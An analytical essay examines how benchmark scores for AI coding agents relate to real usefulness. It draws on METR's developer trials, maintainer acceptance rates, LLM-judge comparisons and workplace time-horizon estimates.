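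Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Mimo V2.5 Pro ranked four or five places higher on a composite of the public benchmarks than on the quality index. Podivilov and colleagues suggest that developers had optimised such models for public benchmarks. A model may also rank low because it doesn't suit the harness. Claude Haiku 4.5's file edits succeeded 66% of the time in Explyt's harness and 93% of the time in Claude Code.

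AgentLens is closer to daily work than a set of bug fixes, but its users are simulated and its main grader is a language model, so it doesn't measure outcomes for real users. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged sessions by agents built on those two models, they chose different winners in 23% of comparisons. In 18% of all comparisons, each chose the agent from its own model family. The study also tests only ranking, so even a correlation of 1 wouldn't show how often any agent's work is good enough to use.

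Sessions that pass the automatic checks can differ a lot in quality. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed the checks in 28 of the 32 sessions and Claude Opus 4.7 in 26, which is too small a difference to matter. But the judge gave Opus 94 out of 100 for its results and DeepSeek 66. For following instructions, Opus got 75 and DeepSeek 53.

### Is real usefulness rising more slowly?

In METR's maintainer study, the adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. The standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. It also depends on which models and projects are included. For models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the test score. METR calls the evidence on trends weak.

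Even if the difference is real, it doesn't show that passing patches were getting worse. METR's adjusted and unadjusted trends imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted acceptance by about 18. Acceptance averaged about 58% of the test score. If that ratio had stayed constant, a 28-point rise in the test score would have come with a 16-point rise in acceptance, slightly less than METR observed. Relative to their starting levels, the two were improving at about the same rate.

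Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that benchmark scores, by their nature, put models in roughly the right order, but equal increases in score need not represent equal increases in ability. Going from 50% to 60% on SWE-bench might require a smaller improvement in ability than going from 85% to 95%, or a larger one. A benchmark can therefore show that agents have improved without showing whether their progress has sped up or slowed down.

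### Two trials with experienced developers

METR has also measured usefulness directly, by testing whether AI saves developers time. From February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

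At the time, the best models could complete 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. A simple calculation shows how such an agent can fail to save time. Suppose a developer needs *T* minutes to do a task alone. With an agent, the developer spends *r* minutes on instructions, waiting and checking, and has to start again if the work is unusable. If the agent succeeds with probability *q*, the expected time is *r* + (1 − *q*)*T*. The agent saves time only if

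*r* < *qT*.

If an agent succeeds at a one-hour task 50% of the time, a developer must spend less than 30 minutes on the agent to save time on average. If only half of the passing work is acceptable, the limit falls to 15 minutes. METR says the gap between what passes tests and what maintainers accept makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). When AI was allowed, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval: 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

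The true speedup was probably larger, because developers avoided the trial when they expected AI to help most. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing to work without AI. Some developers ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR regards the results as only very weak evidence about how much AI's effect had grown since early 2025.

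*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzes the data and estimates an average speedup of 6%, and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This suggests that developers can partly predict where AI will help, though no reanalysis can recover the tasks they never submitted.

Neither trial tested whether a higher-scoring model helps more, because METR didn't assign developers to different models. The first trial shows that a model can score near 50% without saving time for experts working on code they know well. The second can't show how the benefit grew as scores rose, because the developers and their choice of tasks also changed.

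### How a score can understate usefulness

A benchmark normally gives an agent one description of the task and no further help. OpenAI notes that the issues these tasks are based on were written for human collaboration, often with long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. In real use, a developer can answer a question or point out a mistake, so an agent that fails at first may succeed after one comment. Failed work can be useful even without a second attempt. For example, if an agent finds the cause of a bug but writes a poor fix, the developer only has to write a better fix.

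In the calculation above, suppose that 25% of the agent's attempts are acceptable and that a failed attempt still saves half the work. The developer can then spend up to 37.5 minutes on the agent for a one-hour task without losing time. If failed attempts saved nothing, the limit would be 15 minutes, even though the benchmark score would be the same.

People also choose what to delegate. If an agent completes 90% of one kind of task and 10% of another, its score on an equal mix is 50%. Someone who can tell the two kinds apart will give it only the first kind and see it succeed 90% of the time. Task choice also led the trials to understate the benefit, because some developers held back their most suitable tasks.

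Audits of SWE-bench and WebArena found that graders also lower scores by rejecting good work. METR checked for this error using the 31 patches, from 27 tasks, that had failed the tests. Maintainers would have accepted a failed patch for only one of the 27 tasks. But METR didn't choose those patches at random, and even for a random sample the 95% interval would reach 18%. Adjusting for the estimated error rate barely changed METR's main result.

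Large projects provide evidence of usefulness that fixed benchmarks don't. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervising Claude ported about 535,000 lines in 11 days, which is far more work than any SWE-bench task requires. The project was also well suited to an agent, because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do. We can't tell from one success how many similar attempts failed.

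Epoch AI studied the 41 main contributors to Codex, OpenAI's public coding agent. It used language models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the days on which someone contributed included more than 24 hours of estimated work, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

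Human direction is still a large part of these gains. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that its agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people setting the priorities and deciding which results to pursue. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, agents working without help completed 46% of OpenAI's research tasks that take two to four hours. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that an agent's success without help is a poor guide to what a person and an agent can do together.

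Outsiders can check little of the evidence from inside AI companies. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Work that is hard to grade

A computer can largely check the results of rewriting a program or fixing a bug, but not the choice of a research question or the design of an experiment. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between what AI achieves on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They cite their own test of agents on open-ended AI research, in which expert reviewers clearly rejected the best agents' papers. If they are right, scores on automatically graded benchmarks will become a worse guide to progress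 in other work.

METR's latest results partly support them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. Because the tasks are new, tuning on older benchmarks can't easily explain these gains.

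The models did worse on METR's tasks that required judgement. In one task they had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another they had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

These results show a gap, but they don't show that it is growing. Showing growth would require testing successive models on both kinds of work and measuring them on a common scale, and Lewis argues that no such scale exists. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks. The rejected papers were also held to a high standard, since an agent can become much better at research before an expert reviewer accepts its paper. It is therefore reasonable to expect benchmark scores to overstate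 ability in open-ended work, but not to assume that this ability has stopped improving.

### Forecasting success in one workplace

Predicting how often an agent will succeed in a particular job is the most demanding use of a benchmark, because the absolute number has to be right. An employer can't directly compare an agent's time horizon with how long its own experienced staff take on a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a new hire or a freelancer with little knowledge of the project. Someone who knows the code would finish sooner. METR's tasks also come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

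*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google measured in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizon was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam estimated the projected horizons from a general index of AI capability instead of using METR's measurements of these models, so some of the difference may come from the conversion.

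The two kinds of task also differ because benchmark designers try to remove impossible tasks and employees don't. This matters a great deal at an 80% success rate. If 15% of employees' requests were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam's ratios therefore don't show that benchmark horizons are inflated by a factor of 33. But the warning against applying a benchmark horizon directly to a workplace is sound, because an employer's own requests will include impossible ones.

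Agents' success also varies between tasks within a single company. Udinmwen reports that agents at OpenAI succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs but failed in 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs trained models. A team that mostly does one of these jobs needs the figure for that job, because an average over both would not accurately describe either.

Test scores were not equally informative across three open-source Python projects in METR's maintainer study. The adjusted gap between test scores and maintainers' judgments was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. The difference between the scikit-learn and pytest gaps is more than three standard errors. But only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so the larger gap may reflect that person's standards as much as the project's code.
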